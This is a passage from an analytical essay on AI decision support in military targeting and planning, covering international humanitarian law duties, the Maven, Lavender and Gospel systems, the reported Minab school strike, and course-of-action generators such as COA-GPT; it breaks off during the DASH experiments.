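# Decision support systems in morally difficult military choices: comparing courses of action, estimating civilian harm and leaving the decision to a human

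## What the commander decides, and what the system contributes

A military decision support system is software that gives a human decision-maker analyses, predictions or recommendations but does not itself apply force. Armed forces use such systems to identify possible targets in drone video and satellite images, compare plans, predict what an enemy will do and forecast how many civilians an attack may harm. A commander then decides, with advice from intelligence, operations and legal staff. Arthur Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also counts navigation apps as decision support systems. The app proposes a route and shows traffic jams, but the driver still chooses where to turn.

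Older military systems follow rules that people wrote. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and an officer can check the answer by hand. Machine learning systems derive their own rules from examples. Developers supply many images labelled "missile", and the finished system scores a new object by how closely it resembles them. This lets the software handle problems for which nobody could write the rules, but users often cannot tell why the system produced a given output. Holland Michel adds that a system may produce different outputs from the same or similar inputs.

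Speed is a large part of these systems' appeal. Holland Michel cites estimates that they could cut a search for targets from hours to minutes. There is also a humanitarian argument, which the ICRC accepts up to a point. The law expects commanders to assess information from all available sources, and software can process far more of it than a staff can.

An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The two kinds of system can share most of their parts. A recognition program that draws a box around a vehicle on an analyst's screen is decision support, but if engineers connect the same program to the release of a weapon, no person chooses the target any more. The difference is a human decision between the program's output and the use of force, so it matters a good deal how real that decision is. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024),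 in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, argue that the long international debate about autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from systems that may matter more. They also distrust the word "support", because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, and they see many instances where the software seems to weaken it. They keep the term only because it is in common use.

### Two staff processes

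Decision support serves two processes that military staffs carry out every day, and that overlap in practice.

The planning process turns a mission into an order. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) describes the US Army's version as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply critical and creative thinking to a problem, so that the commander can decide well. *Introduction to the Joint Operation Planning Process*, a lesson sheet from the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy, outlines the version that several services use together. The staff first analyses the mission. It then develops several courses of action, each a complete way to carry out the mission, and wargames each one by playing it through against the enemy's likely responses. After the staff compares the courses, the commander approves one and the staff writes the order.

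The order of the planning steps matters for anyone adding software to them. The US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned warns in its planning handbook that errors made early become a growing problem as planning continues. A wrong count of the people in a building, if accepted during mission analysis, will carry over into every option the staff later compares, even though the comparison will look orderly.

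The targeting cycle is the repeated process of choosing, checking, attacking and assessing targets. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases:

1. Set the end state and the commander's objectives.
2. Develop and prioritise targets.
3. Analyse which capabilities could produce the desired effect.
4. Decide, and assign forces.
5. Plan the mission in detail and execute it.
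6. Assess the result.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) follows much the same logic. In practice, staffs return to earlier steps or skip ahead, and the pace varies widely. Deliberate targeting, against targets on a prepared list, can take weeks or months, while dynamic targeting, against a target that has just appeared, may leave only minutes. Planning might cover how to stop rocket fire on a town, while targeting covers narrower questions, such as whether to fire a particular weapon through a particular wall at a given hour. Nadibaidze and colleagues observe that armed forces could use decision support at every step, from tracking a vehicle to calculating a weapon's effects.

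### The rocket cell

An invented case illustrates these processes. A rocket command cell, a small enemy team that directs rocket launches, works on the ground floor of a building 30 metres from an apartment block. According to intelligence, the cell is there this evening. The staff has developed three courses of action, and the commander has to choose one within hours.

| Course of action | In its favour | Against it | Who carries most of the added risk |
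|---|---|---|---|
| Strike from the air tonight | The cell is probably still there, and its rocket attacks stop soonest | Most residents of the block are at home | Residents |
| Raid the building before dawn | Soldiers can see whom they face and can hold their fire | Soldiers may die, and a firefight may reach the block | Soldiers, and residents if the fighting spreads |
| Strike from the air at midday tomorrow | Fewer residents are at home | The cell may have left, and may direct more rockets in the meantime | People within range of the rockets |

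A decision support system could contribute to every entry in this table. It could match tonight's radio traffic to the cell's earlier habits, estimate how many people sleep in the block, model how far blast and fragments will carry, predict the raiding party's losses and give a probability that the cell will still be there at noon. It could also rank the three courses.

### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

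International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three duties on the people who plan or decide such an attack. The standard text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It had 175 ratifications as of June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. The treaty's core rules still bind states that have not joined it. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the trial of a Bosnian Serb general for the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that the protection of civilians from attack is customary law in all armed conflicts. The ICRC counts precautions and proportionality as customary rules too.

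**Distinction**, set out in general terms in Article 48, is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The ground floor meets this test while the cell directs rockets from it, but may not by noon tomorrow. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian under Article 50(1) and presume under Article 52(3) that a house or a school is not in military use.

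Some doubt is nearly always present in war, so the presumption that a person is a civilian needs a threshold. The ICTY judges said that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable, given the attacker's circumstances and information, to believe that the person is a combatant. They set no percentage. An 85 per cent confidence score for a building is evidence for a reasonable belief, but someone still has to ask what the figure refers to and whether it is enough.

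The duty to take **precautions**, set out in Article 57, requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and to choose means and methods of attack that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must also give effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least.

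Article 57 covers much of the commander's problem. Using a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or a different hour is a precaution. The article is the reason the commander is considering the midday strike and, arguably, the raid. Whether either is "feasible", a word the article does not define, depends on the consequences of the delay or the danger to soldiers. A warning would protect the residents, but the people the commander wants to stop might also leave the ground floor.

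Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 51(5)(b) sets out the rule, and Article 57(2)(a)(iii) repeats it as an instruction to planners. It covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, separately or together. It gives no numerical limit and no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Henderson and Reece, in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law* (2018), complain that the treaties leave key terms undefined and that courts have done little to clarify them, which makes the test hard for scholars to explain and for commanders to apply.

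Article 58 also requires the enemy to avoid, as far as it can, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. A command post 30 metres from people's bedrooms is hard to reconcile with that duty. But Article 51(8) explicitly provides that one side's violation does not release the other from its obligations, so the residents keep their full protection whatever the cell has done.

### The reasonable commander

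All three duties concern forecasts and beliefs, so a court needs a way to judge a decision made without knowing the outcome. Under what lawyers call the reasonable commander standard, the court asks what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The Galić judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who made sensible use of what was known at the time, could have foreseen excessive harm to civilians.

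Proportionality depends on the harm and advantage expected before the attack, not on its results. In its summary of the judgment, the ICTY stresses that the rule uses the words "expected" and "anticipated" and does not refer to the actual damage or advantage. It also notes that Germany declared, when it ratified the Protocol, that nobody should judge such decisions with hindsight. This standard can count against an attacker. In one of the Sarajevo shellings, half of the victims were soldiers, but the judges still found the attack disproportionate because excessive civilian harm was clearly to be expected when the attackers planned it.

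Under this test, a decision support system's outputs are part of the information available to the commander, and so is whatever the commander knows, or ought to know, about the system's weaknesses. In the ICRC's view, a commander who relies solely on one system's output to decide, for example, whether a building is a military objective is unlikely to satisfy the obligation to assess all available sources. Ignoring a system that has correctly detected children in the courtyard would be no easier to defend.

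### Questions of fact and questions of value

Some of the commander's questions are factual, such as whether the cell is inside, how many people are in the block, how many of them sleep on the side that faces the blast, and whether the cell will stay until noon. These questions have true answers even when nobody knows them, and better sensors, better models and more time can improve the estimates. Only the chosen course is tested, however, which complicates any later check of the software's record. If the commander strikes tonight, for example, nobody will find out how many soldiers the raid would have lost.

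Other questions would remain even if every estimate were perfect. Suppose the commander knew for certain that tonight's strike would kill four residents and stop the cell, and that waiting until noon would spare the residents but let the cell direct one more salvo at a town. More intelligence could not settle whether four deaths are too many, or how much the salvo should count against them. Bohrer and Osiel argue in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* (2013) that war often makes civilian harm and military advantage impossible to predict, and that even where the facts are fairly clear, reasonable commanders will often weigh the competing considerations differently. On their reading, the law allows for this by using a flexible standard rather than a rule that would produce the same answer every time.

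The commander must also decide who should bear the risk. The raid shifts danger from the residents to the commander's own troops, which is the conflict Bohrer and Osiel name in their subtitle, between "averting civilian casualties" and "safeguarding soldiers". Articles 51 and 57 do not mention the attacker's casualties. Each time commanders choose between a bomb and a patrol, they make a moral judgement, often without saying so, about how much extra danger a soldier should accept to spare a civilian.

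Legality does not settle the choice either. A report of an expert meeting at the ICRC describes incidental civilian harm as possibly "lawful – albeit regrettable", provided that the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. More than one of the three courses might meet those conditions, and the commander would still have to choose among lawful ways of putting people in danger.

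### The machine estimates, the human weighs

The usual answer is a division of labour in which the software handles the facts and the commander handles the values, each doing what it is good at. The ICRC holds a careful version of this position. It accepts that people may use the outputs of target recognition, weapons-effects modelling and collateral damage estimation, but holds that technical indicators can never replace the judgement that the law requires of a human being, and that responsibility cannot pass to a program. Article 57 of the Protocol fits this reading, since it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

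This is a persuasive account of who ought to decide, but it could be wrong in several places about what people and software actually do in a command post.

The estimates have to be good enough to be worth weighing, and users have to know roughly how good they are. It is also important, and difficult, to keep value judgements out of them. The ICRC illustrates how these systems are developing with two example outputs. One classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. The other gives 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and calls a strike with long-range artillery the "best course of action". The percentage is a factual estimate, whether or not it is accurate. "Best" depends on a value judgement, because no program can rank courses of action until someone has decided what counts against them and how heavily. In the rocket case, a ranking that puts the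 midday strike first already includes a weight for a resident's life and another for a soldier's, whether or not anyone entered them explicitly.

Values can also enter earlier, when developers build the system. Holland Michel points out that every system relies on assumptions about what measurable attributes mean, and the ICRC worries about civilians who don't fit those assumptions, such as police officers who lawfully carry guns. An analyst who reads "two armed men" on the screen may take it for an observation, even though a developer's decision about what counts as a sign of hostility has already shaped it.

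The commander must actually do the weighing. That takes time, some understanding of what the software can and cannot take into account, and a real possibility of saying no. Holland Michel describes systems that merge many analyses into a single proposed plan, which the human decision-maker can only approve or reject as a whole. Whether such approval is legally or morally sufficient is disputed, but it involves less judgment than the commander is meant to exercise under this division of labour.

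Commanders may also weigh their options badly without the software, because they get tired and favour some of their own plans. The useful comparison is therefore between a commander with the system and the same commander without it, at two in the morning, with a map, a radio and a staff that has not slept.

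## How the system's picture of a target is built, and how it goes wrong

All three courses of action in the rocket case depend on the claim that an enemy team directs rocket fire from the ground floor. Analysts and programs put that claim together from radio intercepts, video and older records, but the commander will probably see only a symbol on a map with a label and perhaps a percentage. If the label is wrong, choosing carefully between the air strike and the raid will not help the people in the building.

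### From sensor to nomination

Some of the data is new and comes from drones, satellites and radio receivers. The rest comes from databases and can be very old. A former senior US defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency typically produce the targets for American air strikes. Specialists designate a building years ahead, under several layers of oversight, but the entry may then go unchecked until someone considers a strike.

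An object detection program boxes and labels objects in each frame of fresh imagery and gives each label a score. "Launcher, 0.85" means an 85 per cent chance that a launcher is there only if someone has checked the program's calibration on similar images, confirming that about 85 per cent of labels scored 0.85 are correct. An operator may read the score that way without this check. Even a correct label doesn't settle an object's legal status. A detector can recognise a pickup truck, but it takes other evidence to show who drives it and why.

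Data fusion then joins records that seem to concern the same place, vehicle or person. The Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled US military platform built by Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs in this way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to automatically analyze drone video, and the platform now covers everything from targeting to command and control. In Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, Katrina Manson (2024) described a map that marks potential targets with yellow boxes and friendly forces or no-strike zones with blue ones.

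Fusion can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the staff starts with odds of one to ten that a rocket cell is in the building. It then receives a kind of report that is five times as likely when a cell is present as when none is. The odds rise to one to two, a probability of 33 per cent. A second report of the same strength raises them to five to two, or 71 per cent, but only if it is independent of the first. If an informant is repeating what the radio receiver already picked up, the probability stays at 33 per cent. The map may show two icons in either case. It may also show yesterday's intercept beside a building label from 2013 without indicating that the label is thirteen years older.

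Pattern-of-life analysis uses days or weeks of surveillance to establish who is usually where and when. In the rocket case, it might show four men arriving at six each evening, an hour before the radio traffic starts. This can be good evidence, but a bakery's night shift could also arrive at six, and habits may have changed since they were observed.

At the end of the chain, an analyst or a program nominates the target, proposing it for attack and explaining how this would serve the commander's objectives. Software can greatly reduce the staff and time needed. Emelia Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that, with Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People involved in a Pentagon review told the Los Angeles Times that, before the 2026 attack on Iran,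 Maven cut much of the work on lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes.

### How accurate is the detection?

The best-known figures for Maven are from Manson's 2024 article. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These figures are out of date, because computer vision has improved a great deal since. More recent figures on Maven mostly concern its speed and how widely it is used.

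Civilian research gives some idea of the progress. DOTA is a public collection of aerial photographs used to test how well programs find and label planes, ships, vehicles and other objects. Researchers score the programs by mean average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. When Xia and colleagues introduced DOTA in 2018, the best program they tested at drawing tightly fitted boxes around objects scored a little over 50 per cent. By 2025, Yuan and colleagues had reached 82.75 per cent with a program called Strip R-CNN. These scores cannot replace a field test of Maven, because DOTA has no category for rocket launchers or for civilian trucks that look like them, and nobody in the photographs was trying to hide.

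Even a good detection rate is a poor guide on its own to how far to trust an alert, because that also depends on how rare the target is. Suppose a district has 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers. A detector that finds 84 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles will mark 84 launchers and 198 harmless vehicles, so about seven in ten of its alerts will be wrong. Staff told only that the detector is "84 per cent accurate" would greatly overestimate the chance that the next alert is right.

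### The Gospel and Lavender

Two Israeli systems show what nomination can look like on a larger scale. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call. *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023) described the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures for attack. *Lavender* (2024) described the system of that name, which marks people. Six officers told Abraham that Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

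On this account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and then searched for them in the rest of the population. Abraham cites a book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit that lists useful features, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. Many other people also change addresses in wartime. Officers said that the system sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who had taken over a militant's old phone. One source said that the developers had also trained it on employees of the Hamas-run security ministry, whom the source did not regard as militants. A system trained that way will reproduce this loose definition of a militant in every later score, however well it learns.

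Staff reportedly did little to check the system's output. They examined several hundred marked people by hand and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, after which the army approved its wider use. One officer described spending around 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. If the 90 per cent accuracy held across all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them did not belong there even by the army's own definition.

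The Israeli military disputes this account. In its response to the 2024 report, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It has been more open about the Gospel, which it publicly described in November 2023 as a system that quickly produces recommendations for an analyst. It said the aim was for the machine's recommendation to match the human's identification completely.

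In both accounts, software combines the sources and a person gives approval. They differ on what the approval involved, and no public record settles that. The stated aim for the Gospel is odd, because if the unit counts agreement between analyst and machine as success, an analyst may agree without having checked anything.

### The school in Minab

The best-documented failure began with an old record. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. The provincial governor, quoted by Amnesty International, put the strike at 10.45 am, an hour after the operation began. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, at least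 123 of them children.

The American target database still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been part of a Guard compound, and satellite images from 2013 show a single site. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of CNN's reporting. An image from 2018 shows bright walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and had been visible online for years, as Reuters found in a report carried in Aaj News' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence*.

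One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the database from which the military develops its targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains why this could happen. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the central one. Reviewers looked at the Minab building several times after the analyst's note, but none updated the record.

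The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Analysts could not update every record in time. They started with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites until later, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), another summary of CNN's reporting. That order allows for the risk that a target might move, but overlooks the risk that a building's use might change. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

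Accounts differ on what happened to the warnings. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Their expectation is a clear example of one half of automation bias, the tendency to miss what the machine does not flag. CNN's sources said instead that the target-development system did carry warnings that the data was years old and needed another check, and that adding such a site to the strike list required a senior officer's approval. Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*).

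Both could be true if the warnings appeared in one system and the staff who relied on Maven worked in another. The remedies still differ, because better alerts would help people who never saw a warning but would not stop a commander who saw one and approved the target anyway.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but said that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies and anything that would disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already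 caught some anomalies. This suggests the check was technically possible, but does not show that anyone had asked for it before February.

The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams might have caught the error, but nobody from them reviewed the Minab site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but never mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about this building.

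Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the strike to human failures. Former military leaders told the outlet that human reviewers would normally check such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. An optional procedure, target vetting, also tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Centcom carried it out. The false classification was certainly older than Maven. The software seems to have changed how quickly an old mistake could reach a commander's list, and how confident the staff were that something else was checking it.

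### What officials have said, and what is public

Almost everything known about the inside of this process comes from unnamed officials, including the 2019 note, the bypassed warnings, the faith in Maven and the missing review. Several newsrooms have reported their accounts, which are mostly consistent, but outsiders cannot read the documents behind them.

The Pentagon opened its investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside Centcom, who submitted findings in April. Centcom has held them since. In July CNN reported that leaders had not ordered the usual third stage of battle damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence on a strike. A US official said the investigation was meant to replace that stage. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold the report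 until after the elections at the earliest. Both houses of Congress had drafted provisions to force its release. In early December 2026 there was still no sign of a published report.

On 17 September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran announced reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school and concluded that US forces had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It also said that US forces had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is hard to reconcile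 with the officials' claim that the target was a fixed installation carried over from an old list, though the Pentagon's report might explain the discrepancy.

The death tolls vary as well.

| Source | Figure | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Just Security, March | At least 165 | Pupils, teachers and parents |
| Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, March | 168 | All the dead |
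| Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), March | At least 175 | All the dead |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen, July | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iranian officials, in The Straits Times, September | More than 150 | Includes around 120 schoolchildren |

The figures differ partly because the sources count different groups of people. One account gives 168 as the total killed and another gives it as the number of children killed, so somebody may have confused the two, or a later count may have found more victims. When the sources attribute their figures, it is usually to Iranian officials or state media. Independent checking has been difficult because the Iranian authorities shut down the internet on the day of the attack, and Amnesty International could not speak directly to witnesses or victims' families. All the figures show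 that most of the dead were children.

### Why a collateral damage estimate could not have helped

A collateral damage estimate forecasts harm to civilians from an attack on a target already assumed to be military. In Minab the building itself was the supposed target, so nothing in the procedure would have led planners to count the people inside as civilians. Even if they had modelled the blast perfectly, chosen a smaller warhead and picked the aimpoint that best protected the neighbours, the missile would still have hit the school, and greater precision would have made the hit more certain.

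The evidence that the school was the aimpoint is fairly strong. Reuters found that within five kilometres the only places struck between 28 February and 2 March were the school and at least six buildings in the adjacent compound. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, concludes that a precision strike targeted the school directly, so its destruction cannot count as incidental damage from an attack on the base. According to Anzalone's article *UN Report* (2026), on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, the UN mission also rejected the idea of a stray hit. The relevant rule is therefore distinction rather than proportionality, because destroying a primary school offered no military advantage to weigh against the children's deaths.

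Someone preparing the estimate might still have opened a recent image and noticed the playground. That would have corrected the identification. The right response would then have been to take the building off the list, because raising the casualty estimate would have left the misidentification in place.

### What the duty to verify requires

Article 57's duty to do everything feasible to verify a target also applies when the information about the target comes from software. Because planners can choose which datasets feed a system's recommendations and can use its functions for flagging old data, Bo argues that failing to set these properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Bo also concludes that planners must check the recommendation against other sources or current imagery, and that having more people review the same database entry would not meet this requirement.

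*When Intelligence Fails*, as quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), treats the failure to keep intelligence current and verified as a separate violation of Article 57 when the target is a fixed installation that the attacker could easily observe. Under this reading, part of the duty falls years before the attack, on the people who maintain databases and on whoever decides that an analyst's note in one system need not reach another. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) raised the same issue in a July letter to Hegseth, asking what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and why the school stayed on the list for years after an intelligence warning.

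Lack of time is a strong defence for limited checks on a missile launcher about to fire, but a much weaker one for Minab. What is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, and a commander who has 1,000 targets and needs surprise can't study each one for a week. But the United States chose the date of the attack, and the site had not moved in more than a decade. If planners had no time to check it for the first day, they could have left it for the third. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told reporters that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

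The school's location does not change the duty either. Boothby's article raises the question of why Iran would have a school beside a military facility, but as in the rocket case, a breach by the defender would not change the attacker's obligations. If anything, a school next to a base is a reason to check more carefully which building is which.

An honest mistake is not always unlawful, because the law judges commanders on what they reasonably believed. But Lawfare points out that calling a strike a mistake does not excuse it if the attacker failed to take necessary measures, such as keeping its no-strike lists current. Bo adds that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify can be evidence of recklessness.

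In the rocket case, verification starts with the date of the latest observation supporting the label "command cell". The commander also needs to know whether the radio intercept and the informant's report are independent, and whether any analyst has recorded a doubt in a system that doesn't feed the map. A high score doesn't provide this information. If the latest picture of the ground floor is three weeks old and a drone can pass over the building within forty minutes, the commander has time to send the drone.

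## Generating and comparing courses of action

If the drone confirms that the rocket cell is still on the ground floor, the staff then needs a plan. In the invented case, officers who knew the district devised three courses of action. Developers of planning software want their programs to generate such options in seconds, simulate how each would unfold against the enemy, and rank them for the commander.

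### From a mission to candidate plans

The inputs are much the same whatever the software: a mission statement (such as "stop the rocket fire on the town"), a map, a list of available forces, what the staff knows about the enemy, and constraints (such as a deadline or a bridge too weak for tanks). The output is a set of tasks for each unit, with places and times. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) follows the stages of a human staff's planning process and puts great weight on forecasting the enemy's plan. If that forecast is wrong, a good plan based on it may fail even if every unit does its job.

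Many older programs follow rules from doctrine, for example that a force facing a defended river should look for a crossing on the flank. The main advantage of this approach is that an officer can read a rule and disagree with it. But nobody can write a rule for every situation, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of units. Sixteen units can be assigned to four bridges in 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, ways, not counting choices of timing and target.

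A search program tries only a tiny share of the possible plans. It makes a plan, simulates it, scores the result, changes a few tasks and keeps the new version if it scores better. With reinforcement learning, most of the trial and error happens earlier, during training. The program plays thousands of simulated battles and gradually learns which moves tend to earn points. To keep this manageable, the system described in *AI Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro Symbolic Methods* chooses from a small set of meaningful actions. Its developers tested it in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II to which they had added sea and undersea forces.

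### Playing the plan against an opponent

A staff wargame proceeds by action, reaction and counteraction. *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, the Marine Corps Association's outline of the US Marines' method, states that wargaming is meant to test each course of action against a thinking adversary and improve it. It also has planners describe how civilians would react. In a wargame of the raid, one officer moves the soldiers to the door. Another, playing the enemy, sends the cell's members running across the 30 metres to the apartment block. The staff now knows of a danger that the plan did not cover, and can put soldiers between the two buildings before the raid begins.

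Software can simulate the same plan hundreds of times, varying the chance events in each run. Someone then has to decide how to summarize the results. Suppose the night strike kills four residents in every run, while the raid kills nobody in nine runs out of ten and twenty people in the tenth. The raid kills two people on average, half as many as the strike, but its worst result is five times as bad. More runs would make both figures more precise, but the commander would still have to choose between going by the average and going by the worst result.

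Large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to produce answers word by word, can also write up the results of simulations. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, Zhang and Li (2025), who work at the Chinese state company China Electronics Technology Group, used such models to analyse simulated battles between a red and a blue side. The researchers ran five versions of a scenario ten times each. The models extracted the figures, used other programs to calculate hit rates and draw charts, and advised both sides on how to set up their forces. Each report took one to five minutes.

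Three people and three language models marked the reports. On the report comparing different force set-ups, the human markers gave the best version 8.2 out of 10, against 6.6 for the same model without the step-by-step procedure. The marking scheme gave accuracy a weight of 0.3 and attractive layout 0.2. It did not measure whether a side that followed the advice would have done better.

### COA-GPT and its successors

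*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the US Army Research Laboratory, is the best-known early attempt to have a language model write the plans. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, without retraining it. The developers put extracts from military doctrine into the model's instructions, covering manoeuvres such as flank attacks and tasks such as area defence. A planner then added the objective, the terrain, a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position and, in some tests, a map image. COA-GPT returned several named plans with a sketch of each. The planner picked one, asked for changes in ordinary language and approved the result, all within a few minutes.

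Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a StarCraft II scenario in which a force of 16 units had to cross a river, destroy the defenders and seize an objective. They report that it produced sound plans faster than a human expert and did better than reinforcement learning programs. However, the opponent was fairly easy. Unlike the thinking adversary in a staff wargame, the game's standard software moved most of the defenders to fixed positions at the crossings and had them fire at whatever came within range. The human feedback consisted of the same two scripted requests for every plan, so the test could not show much about how well an officer and the program work together.

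A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and 10 for each retreat across a bridge. The score did not include civilians, which is reasonable for a game map without any. But under the same scoring, the night strike on the rocket cell would be close to perfect, because it destroys the enemy, risks no soldiers and loses no points for the civilians it kills.

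The Army has since used COA-GPT as a platform for testing new components. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), soldiers used it in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California, during the service's largest experimental exercise. The developers found that conveying a commander's intent to software was a major difficulty, so leaders can now sketch what they want on a shared map. The Army says the system could cut planning from hours or days to seconds, but reports no measurements from the exercise.

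Other projects aim to cover more of the process. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project begun in March 2025 with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, combines language models with simulations to draft plans and orders and to wargame courses of action automatically. Park and colleagues propose a design in which a language model interprets the order, rules keep the plan within doctrine and learned models do the faster calculations. They describe the last stage as choosing the course most likely to succeed while minimising risks, but do not specify whose risks. They also acknowledge that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how mature any of these systems is.

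### Human and machine plans in the DASH experiments

The most useful public measurements come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments that began in Las Vegas in 2025. After the first experiment, the Air Force said AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

DASH 2, in July 2025, focused on matching weapons to already identified targets. Six companies and one military team watched crews work without software and had two weeks to build tools for them. The final runs compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality. A general on the programme told reporters that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). At those rates, the software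 produced about 400 times as many plans per minute.

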